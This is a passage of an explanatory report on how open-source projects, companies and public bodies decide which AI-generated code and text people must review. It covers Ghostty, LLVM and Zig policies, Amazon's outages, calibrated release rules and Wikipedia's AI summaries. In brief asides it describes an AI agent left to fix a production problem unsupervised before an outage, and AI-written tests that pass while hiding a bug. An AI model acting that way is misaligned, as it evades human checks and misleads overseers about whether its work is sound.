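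Suppose a maintainer has ten hours a week and each review takes half an hour, so he can review 20 pull requests. He used to receive 20, ten of them worth merging. AI then triples the number of poor ones, and he receives ten good and 30 poor. If he can't tell them apart without reading them, he gets to half of the 40 and merges about five good ones. The other good ones wait or go to waste, although their contributors have done nothing differently. If contributors checked their requests and held back 20 of the 30 poor ones, he could keep up again.

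*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular repositories, which hold projects' code and its history, for pull requests whose title or label marked them as "slop", meaning low-quality AI output. It found 1,786 in 76 repositories, and the monthly count rose from a handful in early 2025 to 342 in May 2026. Maintainers merged only 11 and closed half of the rejected ones within about six hours.

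The true number is probably much higher, because many maintainers close bad requests without labelling them. The sample contains only requests that maintainers had already flagged, so the tiny merge rate doesn't mean that AI-written code is nearly always bad. Not all of these requests looked careless, since two-thirds linked to a related report in the project's list of bugs and requested changes.

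Two projects, Hugging Face's Transformers library and Click, received 42% of the flagged requests. Transformers welcomes AI-assisted contributions if the contributor has coordinated and verified them, while Click bans generative AI. Evidently a project can attract many unwanted submissions under either policy.

### What 118 AI policies require

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, studied how popular projects have changed their rules. They took the 1,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars, which users give to projects they like. Each had at least 100 recorded changes, including one in 2026, and was not a copy of another project. Hora and Robbes searched the contribution guides and files with names such as "AI_POLICY" for rules on AI, then read the matches to remove false ones.

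Of the 118 policies found, 51% welcome AI help and 27% permit it without encouraging it, so 78% allow it. The other 22% range from mild discouragement to a ban. Among all the policies, 51% require disclosure of AI use and 74% require a human in the loop.

That means only 88 of the 1,000 projects had a written human-in-the-loop rule. The sample leaves out less popular projects and companies' private code. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a later study of 281 policies, found that 83.3% permit or encourage AI and 14.9% forbid it. Only 43.4% state that contributors are responsible for what they submit.

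Under the new rules, the "human in the loop" includes the contributor, who must read and understand the AI's work before asking for anyone else's time. A maintainer was always in the loop, because somebody has to merge the code.

Disclosure policies are often vaguely worded. Hora and Robbes found policies that apply to "significant", "substantial" or "meaningful" AI help without defining those words. A contributor whose AI tool wrote 40 lines out of 200 could reasonably decide either way about whether to disclose it. The picoclaw project avoids this problem by making every contributor choose one of three descriptions, from fully AI-generated to mostly human-written. Even the 51% figure may be too high, since it includes Electron, a toolkit for desktop apps, whose policy only encourages disclosure.

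### Ghostty: explain it without AI

Ghostty is a terminal program, which people use to type commands to a computer. Ghostty's *AI Usage Policy* requires outside contributors to disclose all AI use, name the tool and describe how much it did. They must also be able to explain, "without the aid of AI tools", what their changes do and how those changes interact with the rest of the system. Under the policy, people who can't do this should not contribute.

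The contributor can still use AI to learn. The contribution guide for Ghostty suggests questioning an AI agent about the code until all the effects of a change are clear. The student with the emoji fix could have an agent write it, and she could then spend an hour asking the agent why it works. She would break the rule only if she submitted the fix without understanding it.

Mitchell Hashimoto, who created Ghostty, introduced a disclosure rule in August 2025. Within weeks, contributors were disclosing AI use in about half of all pull requests, according to SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source*. In January 2026 he tightened the rules, restricting outsiders' AI-assisted work to problems the project had already accepted. Posting as mitchellh in *Updated AI usage policy for contributions* (2026), he estimated that bad contributions had increased at least tenfold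 because they no longer required the effort that used to limit them. By March that restriction on outsiders was gone from the policy. Newcomers must now write a request in their own words for a maintainer to vouch for them before they can submit any code.

People who submit obviously bad AI work go on a public "denouncement list", which other projects can also use to block them. This may deter careless contributors, but it is a heavy punishment for a student's misjudgement, and a wrong entry could get her blocked from several projects.

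The policy exempts maintainers from the AI rules on the grounds that they have proved their judgement. This makes sense if the main problem is strangers who waste reviewers' time, but less sense as a way of catching errors, because trusted people make errors too. The invented citations at Butler Snow, for example, came from a trusted partner.

### LLVM: don't cost more than you contribute

LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, adopted a human-in-the-loop policy after a year of growing "nuisance contributions", according to LLVM's *[docs] Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*.

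LLVM's policy lets contributors use any tool, but they must read and review everything an AI model wrote before asking another member to look at it, and they must be able to answer questions during the review. The contributor remains the author and is fully accountable. Only "substantial" AI content needs a label, which is a vaguer rule than Ghostty's requirement to disclose all AI use.

The central idea of LLVM's policy is that a contribution should be worth more to the project than the time spent reviewing it. LLVM calls contributions that don't meet this standard "extractive". Even a correct change can be extractive. For example, if a contributor sends 3,000 lines of tidier formatting, a maintainer might spend two days confirming that nothing broke, for little benefit.

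The policy lets a maintainer reject a change without proving that AI wrote it. The maintainer pastes in a standard reply asking the contributor to justify the review time, and moderators can lock the conversation if the contributor doesn't improve the change. But nobody can measure a change's value objectively, as the policy states, so the outcome depends on which maintainer reads it.

LLVM also bans AI agents from acting in the project without human approval, except for a bot that maintains certain build files. Nobody may use AI on issues labeled "good first issue". Experienced members leave these easy jobs for beginners to learn from, so an AI fix would save a little work but take away a beginner's chance to learn.

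### Zig: no AI at all

Ghostty is written in the programming language Zig, whose *Code of Conduct* forbids AI-generated code and prose on Zig's official channels. It also forbids using AI to correct spelling, translate messages, find bugs or brainstorm ideas, even if contributors write up the ideas themselves. Under these rules, the student could not report the emoji crash if a chatbot had found it for her. People who don't write English well can post in their own language.

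Loris Cro of the Zig Software Foundation explains the ban in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (Cro, 2026). Guiding a newcomer's change often takes a maintainer longer than writing the code himself. Zig's maintainers do it anyway because some newcomers become trusted experts who contribute for years. They are betting on the person, so a first pull request matters mainly for what it reveals about its author. If she just pastes the maintainer's comments into a chatbot, she learns nothing from the time he put into them.

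Most of the AI-based submissions Zig received were poor. Some contained code that didn't compile, and others were 10,000 lines long and came from first-time contributors. Cro accepts that someone could use AI and still be a good contributor, but more people want to contribute than the team can mentor, so he thinks it is irrational to choose AI users to mentor.

One objection to Zig's ban is that it mostly keeps out honest people, since Zig can't detect all AI use. Cro replies that this misses the point because the aim is to build relationships with capable engineers. That is a fair answer about the project's purpose, but the ban still gives an advantage to people who lie.

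A ban may also lose useful work. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, keeps its own version of Zig and made it compile Bun four times faster. Willison (2026) quotes Bun's statement that it doesn't plan to offer the change to Zig because of the ban. The example is weaker than it looks because, as Willison also reports, a Zig developer said the team would have refused the change anyway, since it affects the design of the language.

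Better AI tools could weaken the case for banning AI-written code. QEMU, software that lets one computer imitate another, also had a ban. In May 2026 Bonzini, in *[PATCH v2] docs/devel* (2026) proposed relaxing it, arguing that a blanket ban had been easy to maintain when AI output was rarely usable on its own.

### How can a project test understanding?

Ghostty and LLVM both rely on contributors understanding the code they submit, but maintainers can't observe that understanding directly, and working code is poor evidence of it. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) found that GitHub's Copilot improved programmers' performance on existing code without a matching gain in comprehension. Participants who repeatedly checked the AI's changes understood more, though this may be because better programmers were more inclined to check.

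*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) tested participants' comprehension with four multiple-choice questions per task, covering how to maintain the code, what it does overall, what happens when it runs, and how its parts fit together. Participants had two to three minutes and could see the code but couldn't use an AI tool, a restriction that a maintainer can't enforce on a stranger over the internet.

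Under Loop's *AI Policy*, maintainers can still question a contributor about specific points and close the pull request if she can't show that she understands it. Good questions would be about choices the code doesn't explain. For example, a student might have to say why she changed the part that reads file names instead of the part that displays them, and what would happen to a name in Arabic.

She could paste these questions into a chatbot too. Zig's maintainers caught some people doing this because the replies were full of mistakes, but better models will make fewer mistakes. Hashimoto plans to require full transcripts of AI sessions once enough tools support it. A transcript would show what the contributor asked, but not whether she read the answers. It would also give the maintainer more to read. A short video call would be harder to fake, but at 15 minutes each, 20 calls would take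 half of the ten-hour week in the earlier example.

Some projects rely on suspicion instead of testing. AI Contribution Policies' *Human Responsible* (2026), a ready-made policy that projects can copy, requires contributors to be able to explain their code line by line, but lets maintainers close anything they believe AI generated, without proof or explanation. It also forbids notes disclosing AI use. In the study by Raskin and colleagues, the only reason maintainers gave for 117 pull requests was that the work looked AI-generated, and they gave no reason for another 439. Only 4.1% of contributors protested, but a wrongly rejected newcomer may leave without protesting.

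Suspicion also discourages contributors from disclosing AI use. They disclosed it at the outset in only 13.9% of the flagged requests, and admitted it after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%. If disclosing AI use gets a request closed, contributors have a reason to hide it.

Asking for evidence about the change may be more practical than asking for evidence that the contributor understands it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with code review experience. Respondents did not reject AI-written changes on principle. They were more willing to review a change if it had a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, and checks beyond the automatic tests. They were also more willing if a person would respond to comments and maintain the code after it was merged. LLVM's policy gives an example of evidence about the change,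 a pull request with a proof from Alive2, which checks whether a compiler optimization preserves a program's meaning. The maintainer can trust that proof without knowing how well the contributor understands it.

None of these rules comes with data on what share of errors contributors catch. The doctors who missed two-thirds of faulty drafts were also checking AI text they planned to send under their own names, which gives some reason for caution. But even a contributor who catches a third of her own errors saves the maintainer some work, and the maintainer still reviews what is left.

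### When projects stop accepting outside code

Written rules only work on people who read them, and *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* (Shigeoka, 2026) describes projects that went further. Ladybird, a web browser in development, stopped taking public pull requests in June 2026. Willison quotes its founder, Andreas Kling, as writing that a large patch once implied enough effort to be "a reasonable proxy for good faith". Kling also worried about attackers who patiently earn trust and then slip in a vulnerability. Ladybird still accepts bug reports and test cases, so outsiders can help without adding to the code its maintainers must review.

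OpenAI did something similar in January 2026 with the public code for Codex, its coding agent. The company closes uninvited pull requests without review because of the work it takes people to review, fix and integrate them. OpenAI is unusually well placed to have AI review the submissions, so its decision suggests that it didn't think AI review would remove enough of that work. The rule covers outsiders and doesn't determine which changes by OpenAI's own staff need a human reviewer.

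### Did Amazon require senior approval?

A company can't reject its own engineers' code as easily as an open-source project can reject a contribution, and AI now writes much of that code. Early in 2026, Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors that AI agents wrote about 50% of the company's code, according to The Stack. That figure doesn't show how much of the code a person read before release.

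In December 2025, an Amazon cloud tool that shows customers their costs went down in one region. An employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent fix a problem without intervening. Amazon blamed a person's mistake in setting access permissions, but said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to the live production system.

In March 2026, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that Amazon's junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's sign-off for every AI-assisted change. The reported cause was a series of outages on the shopping website, one of which stopped customers from checking out for six hours.

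Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools, and gave Fortune (2026) a similar denial about junior and mid-level engineers. It said that only one of the outages involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code.

Internal documents complicate the denial. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays the Financial Times's finding that a briefing named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Senior vice president Dave Treadwell also wrote of introducing "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shopping site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, put the number of systems covered at about 335. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, describes this as a 90-day programme that required two reviewers, formal documentation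 and approval for each change.

Both accounts could be largely true. Treadwell's quoted words cover changes to critical systems, whether or not AI helped write them. Amazon could have tightened review of those systems without requiring approval specifically for engineers who use AI. The evidence for the temporary friction is fairly good, since more than one outlet quotes the documents. The senior sign-off rule has been reported, but Amazon flatly denies it.

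The outage that Amazon connects to AI is a good argument for tying review to the importance of the system. An engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Under a rule that covered only AI-written code, his change might have passed as his own work. A second reviewer for every change to the checkout system would at least have had a chance to question it.

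### AI systems that review code

Companies and projects can also give the first review to another AI system. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied GitHub's Copilot as a reviewer on open-source projects and found that it eased the mental load on maintainers. But after some initial enthusiasm, contributors sent fewer pull requests than a comparison group. They also handed more of the work to agents, more pull requests failed, and it became less clear who was responsible for the code. LLVM doesn't let automated reviewers post comments that no person has checked.

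*AI-driven Software Development* (2026) recommends that AI prepare changes and flag risks, and that people approve the changes, above all those that affect security, the system's basic design or the live service. It gives no catch rates to support this division of work, and a company could instead use a statistical rule to choose which changes skip human review. According to *Vibe Coding*, AI-assisted changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, must carry an "Assisted-by" note, and an AI agent may not add the "Signed-off-by" line that identifies the responsible developer.

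AI-written tests need the same caution as AI-written code. A model may fix a crash with code that wrongly treats every emoji as taking up the same amount of storage, then write a test using only emoji of that size. The test will pass, but the program will still crash on a family emoji, which combines several characters. A maintainer who tries a few awkward file names is more likely to find the fault than one who only checks that the tests pass.

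## Releasing some outputs without review

An open-source maintainer who runs out of time can leave a change unmerged, but an office usually can't leave its customers' letters unsent. When there are more drafts than the office has time to check properly, each check gets shorter. The alternative is to decide openly which outputs can go out unreviewed.

### When there is too much to read

Suppose an office produces 400 AI-drafted outputs a day and a proper check takes six minutes. Reviewing them all takes 40 hours a day, which is full-time work for five people. If output doubles to 800 and the same five people must approve everything, they have three minutes for each. At 1,600 they have 90 seconds, which is enough to read a short letter but not to look anything up.

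Suppose an office produces 400 drafts a day, 5% of them are seriously wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of those. The office then releases eight faulty outputs a day. If the volume doubles to 800 and reviewers have only three minutes per draft, their catch rate might fall to 40%. They would correct 16 drafts a day instead of 12, but the office would release 24 faulty outputs, three times as many as before.

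*Flow-by-Flow* expresses the limit as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs, *L* is the time needed to review each one properly, and *C* is the reviewer time available. It cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get less time per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

Hiring more reviewers postpones the overload by less than one might expect. If the workload grows by a share *g* each year, multiplying the number of reviewers by *k* postpones the overload by ln *k* / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 30% growth, doubling the staff postpones it by 2.6 years. The paper offers its inequality as an untested hypothesis and limits the argument to places where anyone may submit work, such as patent offices and courts. An ordinary office controls its own volume and can stop at 400, an option worth considering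 before anything more complicated.

If the office needs all 800 outputs, it could review half of them properly and release the rest unread. Choosing the half at random would release 28 faulty outputs a day, compared with 24 under hurried review. If the office could sort its drafts so that 36 of the 40 faulty ones were in the reviewed half, only about 18 would be released. Sorting releases fewer faulty outputs than hurried review as long as at least 27 of the 40 are in the reviewed half. The office therefore needs evidence that the drafts it plans to release unread are less likely to be faulty than the others.

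### What 300 clean outputs prove

The simplest evidence is a random sample that experts have checked. If 1% of outputs are wrong, the chance that 300 independent ones are all correct is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An office that finds no errors in 300 can therefore say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%. If *n* checks find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes about 60 checks with no errors, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

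If one of the 300 outputs is wrong, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 1.6%. The bound also has to be calculated separately for each kind of output. If only 30 of the 300 were about health, and none of those were wrong, the office can say only that fewer than about 10% of its health outputs are wrong.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody saw in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects, and an office should likewise ask how thoroughly its checkers look for errors. If the checkers notice only a third of errors, as the doctors in the patient-message simulation did, 300 apparently clean outputs support the claim that the error rate is below 3%.

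### A release rule calibrated by experts

A random sample describes the outputs as a whole. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) proposes a way to find a safer group within them. The method applies to systems in which one AI model writes an answer and a second model, the verifier, scores it from 0 to 1 and suggests improvements. The first model can then try again.

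A release rule has two settings, a passing score and a maximum number of attempts. The system releases the first answer that reaches the score within the allowed attempts, and sends the task to a human expert if none does. A high score doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the verifier may also have misread the question. The organisation therefore calibrates the rule before using it:

1. It lists the candidate rules, chooses the highest error rate it will tolerate among released answers (α), and chooses how much risk it will accept of approving a bad rule (δ).
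2. It runs the system on pilot tasks, picking one of the passing scores at random for each task. An expert grades the first answer that passes as right or wrong. This continues until the experts have graded a fixed number of answers.
3. For each rule, it counts the graded answers that the rule would have released (*R*) and the errors among them (*B*). It then calculates how likely *B* or fewer errors would be if the rule's true error rate were exactly α.
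4. It approves the rules for which that probability is small enough, applying a stricter standard because it is testing many rules at once.
5. It uses the approved rule that releases the largest share of tasks. If it can't approve any, experts handle everything.

Cho and Sun prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate among released answers is at most α. With α at 5% and δ at 10%, a rule tested alone would need 45 clean grades in a row for approval. In their case study, which compares 30 rules, 88 clean grades are enough to approve a rule that allows all ten attempts.

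The proof doesn't require the verifier's scores to be accurate, but it does assume that the pilot tasks are independent and typical of later ones, that both AI models stay the same, and that the experts' grades are correct. The guarantee covers only the average error rate, so a misspelt street name and a wrong medicine dose count equally.

### How much work the rule released

Cho and Sun tested the method on questions about companies' financial reports. One question was how fast a division's service sales grew in the year its product sales were highest, where it is easy to pick the wrong year. A small model, GPT-5.4 mini, wrote the answers, and a stronger one, GPT-6 Luna, checked them. Accuracy was 54% on the first attempt and 89% on the tenth, so releasing every answer would have exceeded the 5% limit.

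They repeated the calibration 30 times for each number of grades. With 1,000 grades, the method approved a rule in only three of the 30 runs, and on average it released 2.5% of new tasks. With 5,000 grades it released 24.2%. It nearly always chose the rule requiring a perfect verifier score within ten attempts.

About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Because this is only three errors among 250 answers, drawn from the same 1,000 test questions every time, the true rate could plausibly be around 3%, which is still within the limit. Simpler rules that relied on several high scores in a row, without expert grading, did worse, either releasing more than three-quarters of tasks with error rates of 5.7% to 8.2% or releasing almost nothing.

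On a harder set of questions, the method approved no rule at the 5% limit even with 800 grades, although the best rule's error rate in the calibration data was 1.5%. The number of grades needed rises roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the true error rate and the limit. In simulations, the number rose from 600 to 16,300 as the gap shrank from five percentage points to one. Cho and Sun prove that no method can avoid this growth in general.

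The study's "experts" were the benchmark's answer key, which the researchers corrected. Real experts make mistakes, and if they noticed only a third of errors, a rule that seemed to meet the 5% error limit could be allowing 15%. Graders should work out the answer from the source before seeing the AI's version.

An office that already reviews all 400 of its daily outputs could collect the grades during that review. Collecting 5,000 would take at least two and a half weeks. If the results resembled those for the financial questions, about 100 outputs could then skip review each day, saving ten hours of work but releasing roughly one error. The office might need far fewer grades if it tested only the strictest passing score. In the case study, most of the grades were used to test looser scores that the method almost never approved.

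### Sorting outputs into tiers

An office choosing which outputs to release without review should first consider the harm they could do, because an average error rate doesn't show which errors would be acceptable. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts automated government decisions into four levels, from "reversible and brief" effects to "irreversible and perpetual" ones. The version before a June 2025 amendment allowed decisions at the lower levels without direct human involvement, but required a person to make the final decision at the higher levels. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the amendment strengthened testing and monitoring.

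The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how the software firm Dayos scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An AI agent handles the safest 60%, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. An engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix for another 30%. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

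The framework gives the company's savings on software licences but no error rate. Failed password resets are also easy to notice, because an employee who still can't log in will complain, whereas someone who reads the wrong closing date for a grant may never find out.

For public-facing text, the audience should therefore count as well as severity and reversibility. More readers means more people harmed, and readers who can't recognise a mistake won't report it. The format also affects reversibility, since staff can correct a web page in a minute but can't recall an email newsletter from 50,000 inboxes. A cautious office would place each type of output according to its worst score on the three questions. A possible scheme looks like this:

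| Tier | Examples | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: serious harm, or hard to undo | Medicine doses, legal deadlines, emergency notices | A subject expert checks every output against its sources | Staff log and correct any errors |
| Middle: moderate harm, correctable, wide audience | Event pages, descriptions of services | A calibrated rule releases some, and people review the rest | Reviewers audit a random third of the unreviewed outputs |
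| Low: slight harm, easily undone, few readers | Thank-you notes, confirmations that a message arrived | Automatic checks only | Staff monitor complaints and audit a random 5% |

Suppose the 400 outputs split into 40 high-tier, 120 middle-tier and 240 low-tier, and the rule releases a quarter of the middle tier. If reviewers spent 12 minutes on each high-tier output and six on each other output they check, review would take about 19 hours a day instead of 40. The same five people could then handle 800 outputs a day. The low-tier audit covers 12 outputs a day, so it would take five weeks without an error to support a claim that the tier's error rate is below 1%.

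When reviewers can't get through even the outputs assigned to them, *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) recommends ranking those outputs by how likely they are to be wrong, the impact of an error, the effort of review and whether a reviewer could do anything about the problem. Reviewers should check a doubtful figure with a published source before an equally doubtful one that nobody in the office can verify.

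The law may rule out parts of the scheme. Georgia's agencies must review all AI-generated content before official use. In the EU, unreviewed text that informs the public on matters of public interest must carry an AI label.

### When the tasks change

An office might calibrate its release rule in spring, when most drafts are about festivals, and still use it in November, when many are about flooding. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested AI decision models under changed conditions and found that one common type of statistical guarantee failed to keep errors within the chosen limit in a third to a half of the tests. When only the mix of cases changed, monitoring the models' confidence did not detect it, but a simple statistical test on the mix of the models' answers detected 95% to 99% of the changes. An office could do something similar by counting its outputs on each subject every week and returning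 to full review when the proportions shift.

Random audits can also keep the rule for skipping review up to date. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (Zhang, Huang and Jin, 2026) presents a method for labelling cells in images of human tissue. An AI model lists the plausible types for each cell, and the system accepts the label without review if the list has at most one entry. Experts also check a random 10% of every batch. If the true type is missing from too many of the lists, the system makes later lists longer, so fewer cells skip review.

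In tests, up to 70% of cells skipped expert review while errors stayed below the 10% target. The guarantee holds even if the cells or the model change, but only in the long run, so errors can exceed the limit in a given week. The limit also applies to errors as a share of all cells, including those sent to an expert. If half the cells skipped review, a 10% limit could allow 20% of the unreviewed labels to be wrong. The method needs a fixed list of possible answers, which a press release doesn't have, but an office can still audit a random sample and tighten its rule for skipping review when it finds more errors.

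The audits must be random, because reviewers who check only outputs that look suspicious or draw complaints learn little about plausible errors that nobody noticed.

### When the model changes

Cho and Sun's guarantee no longer applies once a supplier updates either model. A better model will probably make fewer errors overall, but it may make different ones, and the verifier may miss them. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends writing down in advance which failures are unacceptable, grouping test tasks by type of risk, and running each one several times before adopting an update. An office could keep a few hundred old tasks with known answers to check whether the new model had become worse at something, but it would still need to recalibrate.

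The office could stay on the old version until it has tested the new one, if the supplier allows that. It would then return to full review for about two and a half weeks while experts grade the new model's answers. With an update every three months, the office could still use the release rule for about ten of every 13 weeks. With monthly updates, it would spend more than half its time recalibrating, and the rule would hardly be worthwhile.

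### Disasters too rare for a pilot

If one output in 10,000 would seriously hurt someone, a pilot of 300 outputs has a 3% chance of including such a case, and a sample of 5,000 graded outputs has only a 39% chance. An office that releases 100 unreviewed outputs a day would release a harmful one about every 100 working days.

Splitting the data by type of output leaves even fewer examples of each type. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which studies the actions of AI tools, calculates that its method cannot certify an error limit below 16.7% with five examples of a type. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 practitioners, found that measuring outcomes is a poor basis for trust when feedback is slow or a single bad output would be catastrophic.

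The best reply is to exclude such outputs from the statistical scheme. A fixed rule can send anything that mentions a medicine, a child's safety or a court date to full review, whatever the verifier's score. *RADE* (2026), a framework for weighing the costs of AI systems, similarly sets separate limits on harms that can't sensibly be priced, so that savings elsewhere can't offset them.

This works only if the office can recognise a dangerous case. A draft can look routine even when the message it answers describes an emergency, as with the child who had signs of ketoacidosis. The office should therefore sort by the incoming message as well as the draft. Where an ordinary request can easily contain signs of an emergency, as in a patient inbox, the office shouldn't have a low tier.

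### Keeping reviewers in practice

Reviewers who see fewer outputs may get worse at judging them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that people overseeing AI can eventually lose the skills they need for it, but attributes this to having too much to review. Reviewers who approve hundreds of mostly correct drafts a day don't get much practice either. With selective review, they have more time for each draft, and a larger share of the drafts contain errors. In the 800-output example, 9% of drafts in the reviewed half are faulty, compared with 5% overall.

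New staff are harder to train because they often learn by doing simple tasks, and the AI's output for those tasks is the first to be released without review. IMDA warns that employees may forget how to do essential work by hand, which becomes a serious problem when the AI system is unavailable. It recommends identifying the core skills of each job and giving staff enough training and work to keep them. An office could have junior staff do the low-tier audits with an experienced colleague and write some of the letters themselves before looking at the AI's draft.

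IMDA also suggests tracking how often reviewers change or reject the AI's work and how quickly they respond. A reviewer who approves everything in 20 seconds has probably stopped checking. *Flow-by-Flow* recommends comparing daily workloads with error rates, keeping workloads below the level at which errors start to rise, and regularly planting errors as a check. The six minutes per output in the opening example should come from records like these.

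## Wikipedia's AI summaries and its limits on AI-written text

In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, planned a test that would show readers AI-written summaries no editor had checked. The volunteers who write Wikipedia's articles objected so strongly that the foundation stopped the test. Over the next 14 months, the English edition's volunteers also tightened their own rules. They first moved to delete AI-generated pages that nobody had reviewed, and eventually banned most AI-written article text, even if a person had reviewed it.

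### A test that never started

The foundation's Web Team announced the test on 2 June 2025, according to *Happy 7 millionth!* (Soni, Robertsky and colleagues, 2025), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, The Signpost. The two-week test would have let some readers of the English mobile site opt in to short, simplified summaries, marked "unverified", at the top of articles. Engadget's *Wikipedia cancels plan to test AI summaries after editors skewer the idea* put the audience at about 10% of mobile visitors. By 4 June the foundation's engineers were planning for 20% of logged-out mobile visitors, on 5,341 articles.

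News reports disagree about whether the test ran. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* and The Desk's *Wikipedia pauses test of AI-generated article summaries* (2025) both reported that the test had already shown summaries to readers. The engineers' log, the Wikimedia Foundation's *Deploy Summaries pilot to 20% of anonymous mobile users for 5341 articles*, contradicts them. On 28 May an engineer wrote that the team had missed a step and could not release the feature on any live site before 9 June. The team later abandoned a pending change because the work was "indefinitely paused", and the foundation closed the task as declined. Engadget corrected its story on 13 June to say that the test had never started.

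The confusion may come from an earlier experiment, in which some readers did see the summaries. It ran from 4 to 17 December 2024 among people who had installed a browser extension for trying out new features. Soni and colleagues report that the experiment became known only after the June announcement.

### What the foundation knew about readers

The foundation had identified a real problem. *Simple Article Summaries*, the project's public page on MediaWiki, cites earlier research showing that readers want a quick overview of an article in language they can understand. Much of Wikipedia is written well above the reading level of the average adult. Volunteers have written simpler articles by hand for projects such as Simple English Wikipedia and the Basque Txikipedia, but these projects exist in only a few languages and are hard to expand, partly because editors have to write the same articles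 a second time.

There was much less evidence that AI summaries would help. In October 2024, eight people tried a prototype that showed a summary of the introduction to the dopamine article. They found it easy to use and useful, and trusted it highly. The foundation counted this trust as a good result, but it could equally be a cause for concern, because someone who needs a simple explanation of dopamine would have difficulty noticing a mistake in one.

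In the December experiment, readers opened the summary on 825 of the 10,198 page views where one was available, or 8.09%. The foundation received 101 answers to the question "Was this useful?", and about 76 were yes. The respondents were far from a random sample, because they had chosen to install an experimental extension, open the summary and answer the question. Even a random sample of that size would only put the true share somewhere between 66% and 83%. A reader who believes a false summary will also probably call it useful. The doctors who trusted faulty draft messages to patients made a similar mistake despite their expertise.

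The June test would not have filled this gap. The foundation aimed for readers to open more than 4% of the summaries, with no drop in visit length, pages viewed or clicks through to other articles. It could have met all these targets with summaries that were wrong or left readers no better informed.

### What the editors knew

Editors checked the summaries much as they would check each other's writing. The dopamine example repeatedly broke Wikipedia's style rule on words such as "our", according to Soni and colleagues. An editor called CMD, quoted in *Wikimedia Foundation's plans to introduce AI-generated article summaries to Wikipedia*, thought the model did not seem to be simplifying the article's existing text at all. Editors also found promotional wording and factual errors in the summaries from December, but they did not establish how common the errors were.

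Another worry was neutrality. One editor conceded that individual people bring bias to articles too, but argued that their biases even out when many people edit the same text. A summary written by a single model and placed above the article wouldn't go through that process.

Editors also couldn't have corrected it in the usual way, because the June test only covered displaying summaries, and the foundation had left editing them to a later experiment. Even if editing had been possible, checking 5,341 summaries against their articles would have taken about 890 hours if each took ten minutes. The English edition had passed seven million articles five days before the announcement, and checking a summary for each at the same pace would take nearly 1.2 million hours. Many summaries would need checking again as their articles changed.

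Some editors agreed with the foundation about the problem. One wrote that "most of our technical articles are way too difficult" and had found AI summaries useful on Wikiwand, a site that republishes Wikipedia, but said they too often contained misinformation that wasn't in the article. The Desk also reports a concern that editors' contributions would become less valuable if AI tools took control. That personal stake is a reason to be careful about how much weight to give their anger, but the errors they found were still real.

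### Who was consulted, and when

The foundation had consulted editors, but mostly just a few of them and early on. Participants in an August 2024 session at Wikimania, the movement's annual conference, saw promise in AI-adapted content. They wanted some editorial control over it, clear labels, and a way to correct or flag problems without much work in advance. The June test would have included a label but no way to make corrections.

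A wider survey came just before the planned launch. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Summaries*, a planning task, scheduled the survey for 27 May 2025 on the English edition and a week later on the Spanish, French and Japanese ones. It was to offer editors different ways to add, remove and patrol summaries, which assumed that Wikipedia would have them. The engineers' plan put the public announcement fourth of nine steps, after installing the feature and testing its data collection. By the time most editors heard about it, they could influence little except whether the test went ahead.

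The foundation later promised not to bring a summary feature to Wikipedia without involving editors, according to Engadget. This promise is weaker than it may sound, because "involving" editors could mean asking for their consent or only surveying them again about how to patrol the results.

### Deleting pages that nobody reviewed

Editors were already having trouble with AI text that other volunteers added to articles. Princeton University researchers estimated that about 5% of roughly 3,000 new English articles from August 2024 were AI-generated. Deleting a bad article normally requires a week-long discussion, but a chatbot can write one in under a minute. In August 2025 editors therefore adopted a criterion for "speedy deletion", which lets an administrator (a volunteer with extra powers) remove a page without that discussion. One editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy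 Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* argued that editors need to be able to delete bogus content as quickly as it can be generated.

The criterion, known as G15, covered "LLM-generated pages without human review" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT). Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* gives two kinds of evidence:

- phrases addressed to the chatbot's user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on";
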